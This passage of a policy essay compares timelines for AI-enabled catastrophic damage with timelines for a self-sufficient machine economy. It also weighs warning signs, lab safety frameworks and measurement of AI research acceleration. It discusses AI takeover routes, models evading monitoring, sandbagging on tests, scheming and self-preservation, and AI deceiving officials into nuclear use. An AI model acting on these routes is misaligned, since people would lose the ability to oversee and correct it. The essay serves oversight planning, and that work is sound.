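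From the end of 2026, Cotra's median date for production parity is about five and a half years away, Greenblatt's is about eight, and the earliest date Lee finds plausible for self-sufficiency is nearly 20. From the end of 2028, each interval is two years shorter. A reasonable estimate is therefore that replacement will become possible 4 to 20 years after catastrophic damage does. The lower half of that range depends on robots becoming durable soon, and there is little evidence of that yet. AI forecasters have also been too early before. If progress towards production parity ran at 65% of the expected pace, as progress on AI 2027's predictions did, Cotra's median would move from mid-2032 to about the end of 2035.

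The two thresholds could be about two years apart if AI does not enable a catastrophe until the end of 2028 and the first machine economy appears in early 2031. They could also be more than 20 years apart, and Lee's median forecast implies almost 50. But Lee bases that forecast mainly on how slowly human engineers have brought robots into use. AI that could do most engineering research might solve the remaining problems much faster, although it would still have to build and test its designs.

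Automating AI research is the most likely way to shorten the interval. Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% after seeing how well AI did on large software projects. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects the resulting systems to learn new skills, including how to control robots and run a chip factory, from far less data than today's systems need. That would improve the control of robots immediately and their bodies more slowly. The small, growing machines that Turchin and Cotra imagine could avoid the problem of robot bodies, but nobody has shown that they would work.

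Demand for chips could also shorten the interval without any breakthrough, because it gives companies a reason to automate new factories from the start. In a military race, governments might also pay to automate mines, shipyards and power plants with robots that would lose money in an ordinary business.

Better security would also shorten the interval, by delaying the first threshold rather than bringing the second forward. If power companies fixed the old weaknesses that attackers now exploit, catastrophic attacks might become possible only a few years before a machine economy, and people would be safer. A major catastrophe could lengthen the interval by destroying the factories that would have built the robots.

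An AI might stop needing most people well before the interval ends, so Cotra expects the stages in which it still needs some people to matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency.

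## What would be visible beforehand

A machine economy needs mines, factories and power plants, so it should be easier to see coming than a cyberattack or an epidemic. How much this helps depends on lead time, the interval between the first detectable sign of an outcome and the point when nobody can stop it. In that interval, somebody has to notice the sign, understand it and act. In past attacks and weapons programmes, people have failed at each of these steps.

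### Cyberattacks, disease and nuclear weapons

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. They had broken into the power companies' office networks at least six months earlier, then stolen passwords and studied the control systems undetected. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt services in a crisis, but spies who only want documents can leave similar traces.

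AI may shorten the interval between intrusion and damage. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to compromise the UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of noticing an intruder on any given day. Over 180 days, its chance of noticing is

1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.84

but if the intruder needs only one day, it is 1%. A hurried attacker might be easier to spot, and learning to damage machinery could take longer than breaking in. But a company that relies on catching intruders during a long stay would lose most of its chances.

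Work on biological weapons is easier to hide, because a weapons laboratory can look like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a harmless strain of anthrax in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but officials did not recognize the release as an attack until after the cult used nerve gas on the subway in 1995.

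The first clear sign of a biological attack may therefore be sick people. By then it is too late to prevent the attack, but there is still time to limit it. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner means an eighth as many cases to trace and isolate. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises about an AI-aided biological threat and proposes capabilities that include better biological surveillance, early warning and monitoring of proliferation.

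Building a nuclear weapon takes years and leaves more evidence, though observers can misread it. Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001. American analysts had satellite images of the building but could not tell what it was for until 2007, when they obtained photographs from inside. Israel bombed the reactor that September.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) treats the problem as a race between detection and concealment. One of its simulations assumes 0.05 attempts a year to build a bomb, or one every 20 years. At that rate, if inspectors and satellites catch 90% of attempts, the chance that they miss at least one in a decade is

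1 − e^(−0.05 × 10 × 0.1) ≈ 0.05

If AI helped the builders hide so well that only half were caught, the figure would be about 22%. The organization that watches for nuclear tests aims to detect at least 90% of one-kiloton explosions, but a test happens only after somebody has built a weapon.

An AI that misused existing weapons would leave none of this evidence. According to The Sociable, RAND's 2025 extinction report considered several ways this could happen. A government could deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions, which officials would know about well in advance. An AI could also deceive those officials with propaganda about a rival or false technical data, or break into the weapons' control systems. In those last two cases, the last warning would be the launch, minutes before impact.

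Warnings that short are also dangerous when they are false. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could make it easier to locate missiles and submarines. Nuclear states would then fear losing their weapons in a surprise attack and would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

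### RAND's requirements as warning signs

RAND identifies four requirements for an AI to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of physical systems, independence from human maintainers, and skill at persuasion or deception. Each can serve as a risk indicator, but some are easier to observe than others. Contracts and engineering records can show which power plants or weapons an AI controls, and anyone who visits a data centre can see the robots that maintain it. An objective has no physical form, and an AI that is good at deception would hide the evidence of both its objective and its skill.

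The indicators also need to appear together. Companies already want AI that runs machinery and robots that repair it, so neither would be a good warning sign alone. In Scientific American, the report's lead author, Michael Vermeer, considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. But waiting for all four could be a mistake. According to The Sociable's summary of the disease scenario, the AI would need either capable robots or human help, so a shortage of robots would offer little protection if it could hire people. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction, so a takeover could succeed before all four indicators appeared.

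A model's objectives and deception may still show up in its behaviour. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that would signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. Its seven indicators include scheming, self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission.

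All seven behaviours have already appeared in experiments or in use, so another example is only a weak warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore propose a scale based on where and how often the behaviours occur. Level 1 covers cases seen only in research. Level 4 covers widespread incidents in deployed systems, several indicators appearing in one case, and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work, so control has already been lost and the level cannot serve as a warning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on which warning signs are best.

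### The physical traces of replacement

Robot production is the easiest sign to measure. Forethought reports that the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, or about 12% a year. If robots began to double every year, anyone counting shipments would notice quickly. But solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at some point, so fast growth can simply mean people want the product.

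Economic statistics would also show machinery and construction taking a much larger share of output, as they do in Binder's model. Mines would expand, and factories and solar farms would cover more land. Permits, customs records and satellite images would each show some of this.

A factory that runs without people uses plenty of electricity and receives deliveries, but its car park is empty. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since the early 2000s, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision, though it still relies on people for supplies and repairs. A more worrying sign would be a factory that ran for a year with machines doing all its repairs, especially if its suppliers could do the same.

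Electricity use is a weaker sign than it seems. In one calculation, Forethought assumes robots as efficient as the human body, which runs on about 100 watts. Ten million of them would use

10,000,000 × 100 W = 1 GW

or roughly the output of one large power station. Even if real robots needed ten times as much, the increase would be hard to pick out from the growth of data centres. The mines, smelters and chip factories behind the robots would use far more, but they also supply people.

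The most direct measure of AI's independence from humans is the number of people the AI production stack needs, and nobody tracks it. Employment figures are a poor substitute because they don't show how many workers are indispensable. A plant with 1,000 employees might be able to run with ten, and a company that has cut its staff to ten might still need all of them. Strikes and epidemics offer a partial test, because they show how long output continues when workers stay away. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Cotra asks how many people could die today without affecting the AIs.

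Ecology may offer other measures, since it studies what populations need to grow. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models of populations and ecosystems.

### What Cotra and Lee would watch

In the June 2026 interview, Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would expect to see within two to three years if self-sufficient AI were on track to arrive within ten, and their answers largely agreed. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, and especially what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra would plot the quality of robot hands and how fast factories make humanoids, and would expect general-purpose robot control to improve noticeably. If robot control stagnated, Cotra would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer.

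Cotra would also want to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows. If not, engineers still lack some essential knowledge, and a forecast based on production trends would be too optimistic.

Lee and Cotra disagree about specialized robots. Lee expects a robot bolted to the factory floor to do most jobs more cheaply than a humanoid, with a person nearby to carry parts or make repairs. On this view, specialized robots could spread through industry while people remained essential, and humanoids are the "canary in the coal mine" because they can take over the remaining work. Cotra replies that specialized machines could still greatly reduce the number of people AI needs, and would track automation across the whole production stack, whatever shape the robots take. But Cotra accepts that the last jobs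 might require humanoids or something more exotic.

Lee has a good reason not to rely on a count of all robots, because the number of robots can grow along with the number of people they depend on. If machines do 98% of the work in an industry and its output grows tenfold, the other 2% will take ten times as many people as before.

Humanoid robot production could also be a misleading sign. Forethought expects humanoids to be common at first, because most equipment is designed for human workers, and then to be replaced by other designs as factories are rebuilt around machines. A fall in production could therefore mean either that people were keeping the last jobs or that no factory jobs still required a human shape. Counting the people still needed would distinguish the two.

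### Comparing the signs

The lead times below are rough estimates from these cases and forecasts. They assume that someone is looking.

| Sign | Lead time | Who could see it | Likely false alarm | Response it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders in a utility's network | Months or years in past cases, perhaps hours with AI | The utility, security firms, intelligence agencies | Spying or theft | Remove the intruders, run equipment by hand |
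| Suspicious laboratory work | Weeks to years | Suppliers, colleagues, inspectors | Medical research | Inspect the laboratory, refuse sales |
| Unusual cases of disease | None before the attack, days or weeks before it spreads widely | Hospitals, public health laboratories | A natural outbreak | Isolate cases, develop treatments |
| Construction of a secret nuclear plant | Years | Satellites, inspectors, informants | A civilian building | Inspections, sanctions |
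| Missile launch | Minutes | Early-warning systems | Sunlight, research rockets | Wait for confirmation, take shelter |
| People rarely overrule AI | Years | Employers, regulators | The AI has become more accurate | Return some decisions to people |
| Robot numbers double every year | About three to ten years | Manufacturers, customs officials | A popular product | License factories, require shutdown controls |
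| Factories repair themselves for a year | Several years | Owners, inspectors, power companies | Repairs by outside contractors | Keep trained crews and manual controls |
| AI needs far fewer people | Years, or less if the last jobs disappear together | Companies, if they share their records | Work has moved to another firm | Preserve skills, keep some tasks for people |
| One operator gains control of many robots | Minutes to days | Robot makers, security teams | A routine software update | Block the update, disconnect the robots |

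### Does replacement give ample warning?

Several of the slow signs in the table concern replacement, which supports the view that it would give more warning than an attack. But exponential growth leaves less time than it seems to. If robots double in number every T years, and governments become alarmed when there are a tenth as many as a self-sufficient AI would need, the time remaining is

T × log₂10 ≈ 3.3T

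If governments became alarmed when the number of robots reached a tenth of what the machines would need, they would have 20 years to act at the latest recorded doubling time of six years, but only 3.3 years if robots doubled annually. Governments would also have to know how many robots are enough. If their estimate were ten times too high, they would not become alarmed until the day the machines had enough.

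People would also have to recognize the growth as dangerous. Companies would probably build a machine economy openly and for profit, and governments would help pay for it. Forethought expects that cheap robot labour would make it possible to relieve hunger and disease, and would also give rival states new military technology to compete over. The statistics that would reveal a machine economy are the ones politicians cite as evidence of success. Like the analysts who saw Syria's reactor, observers could have clear images of the buildings without knowing how those buildings would affect people.

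Those images mostly don't show what separates ordinary automation from dangerous independence. Two factories that look identical could differ in whether a human crew could still take over, whether the owner could switch the machines off, and whether the machines took orders from the owner or from a system that controlled thousands of other factories. Inspectors could check all three, but only with access to the software and permission to test the controls. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* warns that AI systems may become harder to monitor as they become more autonomous, and that policymakers will have to decide under uncertainty.

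### Control can change overnight

The number of machines may matter less than who controls them. In a paper on robotics and advanced AI, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from becoming AI-enabled adversaries. In a hypothetical scenario from a RAND exercise, AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. Years of production statistics would not show when such a change in control would happen.

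In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Robots that accept updates without local approval could be taken over about as quickly. An AI that gained control of them this way might still need people to mine ore and make chips, so this would be a sign of an AI taking over before it could replace them. Signed updates and independent off switches would help, and according to the robotics paper, existing security practices could reduce the risk if companies applied them properly.

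The tiny self-copying machines that Cotra and Turchin imagine might not even leave production statistics. To an outsider, the laboratory research behind them could look like ordinary biotechnology. Suppose one gram of such machines doubled every day. After 30 days there would be

2³⁰ g ≈ 1,070 tonnes

but after 20 days there would be only about a tonne, which would fit in a van. Such machines are still hypothetical and would need materials and energy, but counting robots would give no warning of them.

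### When turning back costs too much

Slow signs can also continue after it is too late to act on them. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux argues that there may be no clear moment when people lose control. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon model how groups make decisions as AI joins them. People can lose influence because AI replaces them or joins the group that decides. An AI can also choose which options people see. Boudreaux considers this the hardest to notice because nobody sees the options it leaves out.

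Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI makes. Overrides can fall because the AI improves or because people stop checking it. If an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and people correct every mistake, overrides will fall by 90% with no loss of control. An employer could tell which is happening by planting known errors and counting how many of them people catch.

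By the time the trend is clear, people may have lost the skills to take decisions back, and removing AI from many institutions at once could be very expensive. Suppose AI-run machines produce 1% of a country's output, their share doubles every year, and voters will accept a shutdown that costs up to 5%. The shutdown becomes unacceptable after

log₂5 ≈ 2.3 years

when people still produce 95% of everything. Voters might accept a much larger loss if they were frightened enough. Britain's output fell by about a fifth in the spring of 2020, when the country locked down against COVID-19, and a limit of 20% would extend the window to 4.3 years. But people could see hospitals filling up in 2020 and expected the restrictions to end. A government that wanted to shut down a profitable machine economy would have to ask for a lasting sacrifice before anyone had been hurt.

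## What evaluations and monitoring cover now, and what they should target

Governments and companies can act faster on a warning if they have agreed beforehand what counts as one and how they will respond. AI developers and lawmakers have started to do this for weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. None of the main frameworks has a threshold for the ability to run a physical economy without people.

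### What existing thresholds measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon whose effects would be at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

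Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The remaining threshold covers AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields where rapid progress could upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI.

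Energy and robotics are among the things a machine economy would need most, but for now Anthropic tests only the automation of AI research. It argues that this research suits AI's current strengths, is easier to assess, and could quickly lead to all the other threats. Those are good reasons to start there, but even a test of robotics research would not measure self-sufficiency, which also depends on how many robots exist.

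The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI lists self-copying and long-range autonomy as subjects for research but sets no levels for them.

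The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. It also takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment, based on whether a model could reason well enough to undermine human control.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but they set their own thresholds. The capabilities they should consider include self-copying, automated AI research and control of physical systems. Of all the capabilities in these frameworks, control of physical systems is the closest to self-sufficiency, but an AI that can operate a crane may be unable to repair it or build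 another.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, an AI must help with weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evade control. An AI that took lasting control without hurting anyone or damaging property would fall outside that definition. A gradual loss of control through many small incidents might also fall outside it, although developers must report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls.

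| Framework | Damage | Early steps toward takeover | Physical self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Sabotage, automated AI research | Names energy and robotics research but does not test them yet |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | AI self-improvement, with self-copying and autonomy under study | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Automated AI research, reasoning that could undermine control | Nothing |
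| EU code | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Loss of control, including self-copying and automated AI research | Considers control of machines, not the ability to make or repair them |
| SB 53 | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes | Evading control, if the harm is large enough | Nothing |

Manipulation could go in either of the middle columns, because it could help a person cause harm or help an AI gain influence. A self-copying test checks whether a model can get more copies of itself running on other people's computers. It doesn't test whether AIs could form the self-sufficient population Cotra describes, because the copies would still need people to supply electricity and replace chips.

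Tests for sabotage have a different weakness, because a model might hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also acknowledged that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believed, and that models might recognize tests more often than the company knew. A model could also hide its ability on a hacking test by doing poorly, but a successful attack is strong evidence that it can hack.

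### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Of the early steps toward AI takeover, automated AI research has the most evidence behind it. From August to October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

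Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into a single index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's tentative guess was that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent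 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Twice that rate of progress means two such years in one, or

9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the rest:

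81 / 3 = 27 = 3³

Researchers would therefore have to make three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a range of two to three years' worth because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to increase four- to ninefold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks the factor may now be about ten because researchers have already found the easiest improvements.

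Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which agrees with the calculation but is weak evidence for it, because employees are poor judges of their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. The amount of code written is also a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

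The acceleration surprised several forecasters. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But doubling the pace of AI progress doesn't halve the time until machines can replace people, because mines and chip factories still take time to build.

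### A threshold that Anthropic has met

Under its policy, Anthropic would cross its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also cross the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" progress at double the fastest sustained rate it achieved without much help from AI. In the second case, automation must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

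On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document saying that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the safety document is about a single model, while the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

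A warning based on expected acceleration can come earlier than one based on benchmarks, which show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had previously recognized an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't judge the forecast, because the filing doesn't give the size or date of the expected speed-up.

Measurements alone would not have settled the matter either. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic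 leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July, while Cotra thinks the later evidence shows that it has been. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, so even with a precise threshold, we can't tell exactly when it has been crossed.

The policy plans mainly for better security and closer monitoring. Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company met another goal, building an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards, after comparing the system with outside researchers who had searched for flaws in the biological-weapons safeguards.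 The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't, arguing that less careful developers would then set the pace.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause limits misuse by customers, but not necessarily Anthropic's own use of the models, which is what speeds up its research. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that Anthropic had no plan for letting Claude safely design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and was considering a policy change to keep people in control. A policy that kept people in control of that work would address takeover more directly than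 a pause in releases.

### Measuring oversight as well as speed

The pace of research shows how quickly new capabilities might arrive, but not whether people still understand the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

Suppose that each week AI agents make 10,000 changes that need review, and people review 6,000. The gap is 4,000. If the agents then make three times as many changes and people review twice as many, the gap becomes

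30,000 − 12,000 = 18,000

People would oversee more work than ever, but the amount of unreviewed work would more than quadruple. AI could narrow the gap by reviewing changes itself or making fewer mistakes. Whether that helps depends on how well people can check the AI reviewers.

Chan and colleagues suggest more than a dozen metrics that can compensate for one another's weaknesses. Companies could easily record how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power, and how they split their research budget between capital and staff. They could also record which decisions they leave to AI, what their AI systems have permission to do, and how researchers spend their time. It would take more work to count attempts by AI to subvert controls, or to re-examine past work for errors that reviewers missed. A company that gave AI more important decisions while finding more defects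 in its work would have clear reason for concern.

Because some of this information is commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. They also want companies to compare the automation of safety research and capabilities research. If AI speeds up only the work that is easy to measure, new capabilities could arrive faster than the safeguards they require.

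Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks in AI research and rates how far AI has automated each one. A score of 0 means that AI adds nothing, 3 that it does large parts of the task under close direction, and 5 that it works with little or no human involvement. Comparing a benchmark with the list would show which parts of the job the benchmark leaves out. For example, a model might write excellent code for an experiment but be unable to decide which experiment is worth running. The scores are subjective, and automated research might not follow the same steps as human research, since AI systems that share information directly would not need to write memos to one another.

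### The choice between damage and takeover

The strongest reason to concentrate on damage is urgency. AI could plausibly enable a small group to cause a catastrophe by the end of 2028, years before machines could replace people. Many groups might try, including some that don't care whether AI or civilization survives, and there might be only a few hours' warning. Evaluators can also test AI for the relevant skills now and give the results to people who know how to use them, such as software companies and power-plant operators.

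Someone who puts takeover first can reply that power companies and governments already have reasons to prevent damage, because a blackout loses the company money and the government votes. No company loses money when AI gradually becomes less dependent on people, and some will profit from it. Public money might therefore achieve more by paying for warnings of this shift, which nobody else has a reason to provide. Most catastrophes also leave survivors and governments that can learn from them, while a takeover by definition can't be reversed.

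The permanence of an AI takeover is a good reason to start work on preventing it early, before machines are self-sufficient, since an AI could gain lasting control while it still needed millions of workers. The signs to watch for are AI's growing control over important decisions and its falling dependence on people.

The best objection to this approach is that nobody knows what to do with an ambiguous warning of takeover. If a test shows that a model can break into a power company, the obvious response is to fix the weakness. No response is obvious when people overrule AI less often, because the change could be harmless. If governments respond to too many harmless trends, they may ignore the dangerous one. Repeated attacks could also leave governments too weak or distracted to govern AI, in which case preventing damage would help prevent takeover.

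These arguments don't settle whether damage or takeover should take priority. Damage is more likely soon and easier to respond to, but takeover could cause a much larger loss.

### Comparing the measures with invented numbers

One way to compare the two priorities is to estimate the harm each warning system would prevent in a year. Let p be the yearly probability of the outcome, L the loss it would cause, w the chance that the warning comes in time, and r the chance that a response then works. The value of the system is

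V = p × L × w × r

Every number in this table is invented. A loss of 100 represents a severe catastrophe.

| What the system watches for | p | L | w | r | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on infrastructure and work on weapons | 2% | 100 | 30% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Loss of control over AI | 0.2% | 5,000 | 40% | 5% | 0.20 |
| Machines becoming independent of people | 0.02% | 5,000 | 80% | 10% | 0.08 |

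With these inputs, monitoring for attacks is worth the most. But the inputs are multiplied together, so monitoring for loss of control would rank first if any one of its four inputs rose by more than half, for instance if the chance of a successful response rose from 5% to 8%. Developing and practising a response, such as disconnecting a compromised AI without shutting down the hospitals that rely on it, can therefore be worth as much as better detection.

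People disagree about the loss more than any other input, so it is the most likely to reverse the ranking, even among people who agree on every probability. If a catastrophe killed one million people and a takeover killed all eight billion, the takeover would be 8,000 times as bad instead of 50. The value of watching for loss of control would then rise from 0.20 to 32, more than a hundred times the value of watching for attacks. But someone who expected people to live comfortably under AI rule might put the loss at 1,000, which would lower the value to 0.04.

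Better detection alone could not put machine independence first. Even if the warning were certain to come in time, V would rise only from 0.08 to 0.10. A later and clearer alarm would make things worse. Suppose a system waited for full self-sufficiency, so that w rose to 95% but r fell to 0.2%. Its value would be

0.0002 × 5,000 × 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0019

or about a fortieth of the value of the earlier, less certain warning.

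Cost can also change the order. If the three systems cost $30 million, $20 million and $2 million a year, their values per million dollars would be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04. Tracking machine independence would then be the best use of the first $2 million, even though it prevents the least harm in total. This seems realistic, because counting robots and workers should cost much less than building practice networks or monitoring millions of AI users. The formula treats each system separately, but some measures would help with several outcomes. For example, a log of AI agents' actions inside a company could reveal both a criminal using stolen access and a model evading its controls.

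### Who should watch for what

Tests, monitoring and statistics detect different things, so they suit different outcomes. A model test can reveal a dangerous skill before release. This matters most for models anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them later. Monitoring can reveal an attack or a change of control as it happens, but it misses people who run a model on their own computers. Industrial statistics can show that machines depend less on people, but they change too slowly to reveal an attack.

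The following division gives each measure an owner and a response. The triggers are proposals, and governments would have to set the exact levels.

| Measure | Owner | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking and weapons skills | Developers, with checks by government institutes such as AISI | A model defeats an actively defended network, or gives novices substantial help in a real laboratory | Delay release, restrict access, give defenders time to prepare |
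| Tests of sabotage and self-copying | Developers and outside evaluators | A model evades realistic monitoring | Remove its permissions and keep it away from the training of its successors |
| Monitoring of AI use | AI and cloud companies | One user or agent probes several utilities | Suspend access, warn the utilities and the national cyber agency |
| Monitoring of infrastructure and robots | Operators and robot makers | An intrusion, or an unexplained change in who controls the machines | Disconnect them and switch to manual operation |
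| Measures of research automation | Developers, reporting confidentially to a government | Progress is likely to double, or unreviewed work keeps growing | Limit the use of AI in research until oversight catches up |
| Industrial statistics | National statistics offices and energy regulators | The number of people AI needs falls below an agreed level | Require trained human crews, manual controls and independent off switches |

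Developers should not be solely responsible for the first two rows, because they lose money when a test delays a product. Government institutes also need to keep making the tests harder. Once a model succeeds in every run, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's hardest network, the test can't measure further improvement. Adding live defenders would make the tests more like a real attack and show how often defenders notice one.

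The response to research automation would be the hardest to enforce. A company that limits its use of AI may fall behind a rival that doesn't, which is why Anthropic makes some of its commitments conditional on what competitors do. A government could apply the same trigger to every developer in its territory, but developers elsewhere would still have an advantage unless their governments agreed to apply it too.

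Most of the immediate evaluation and monitoring effort should cover attacks and control over AI inside the companies that build it. Models already have many of the relevant skills, and the owners listed in those rows can act within days. The industrial statistics need less money, but work on them should also start now because measuring a decline requires a baseline.

### Counting the people AI still needs

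The most useful of those statistics would come from Cotra's proposed map of the AI production stack. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Cotra wants to know whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because an AI could coerce or recruit a small enough workforce.

For each stage, the map would need to record how many people are indispensable, where they work, and how long output would continue without them. It should also separate skilled workers from people who could do the job with an AI instructing them through an earpiece. Suppose a chip factory employs 5,000 people but could run for a year with 500 specialists and 300 people who need no special training. If AI learned the specialists' tacit knowledge, the factory might still need 800 people, but the AI could replace any of them with an untrained person.

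The US government's database of occupations covers about 1,000 jobs, but Epoch AI found its descriptions too vague to track the automation of AI research. Someone mapping automation in chip factories, power plants and mines would face the same problem in hundreds of industries. It would make sense to begin with the stages of production whose failure would stop AI soonest.

The level that triggers a response should depend on how fast the number is falling. If it halves every h years, the time it takes to fall from one million to 1,000 is

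h × log₂1,000 ≈ 10h

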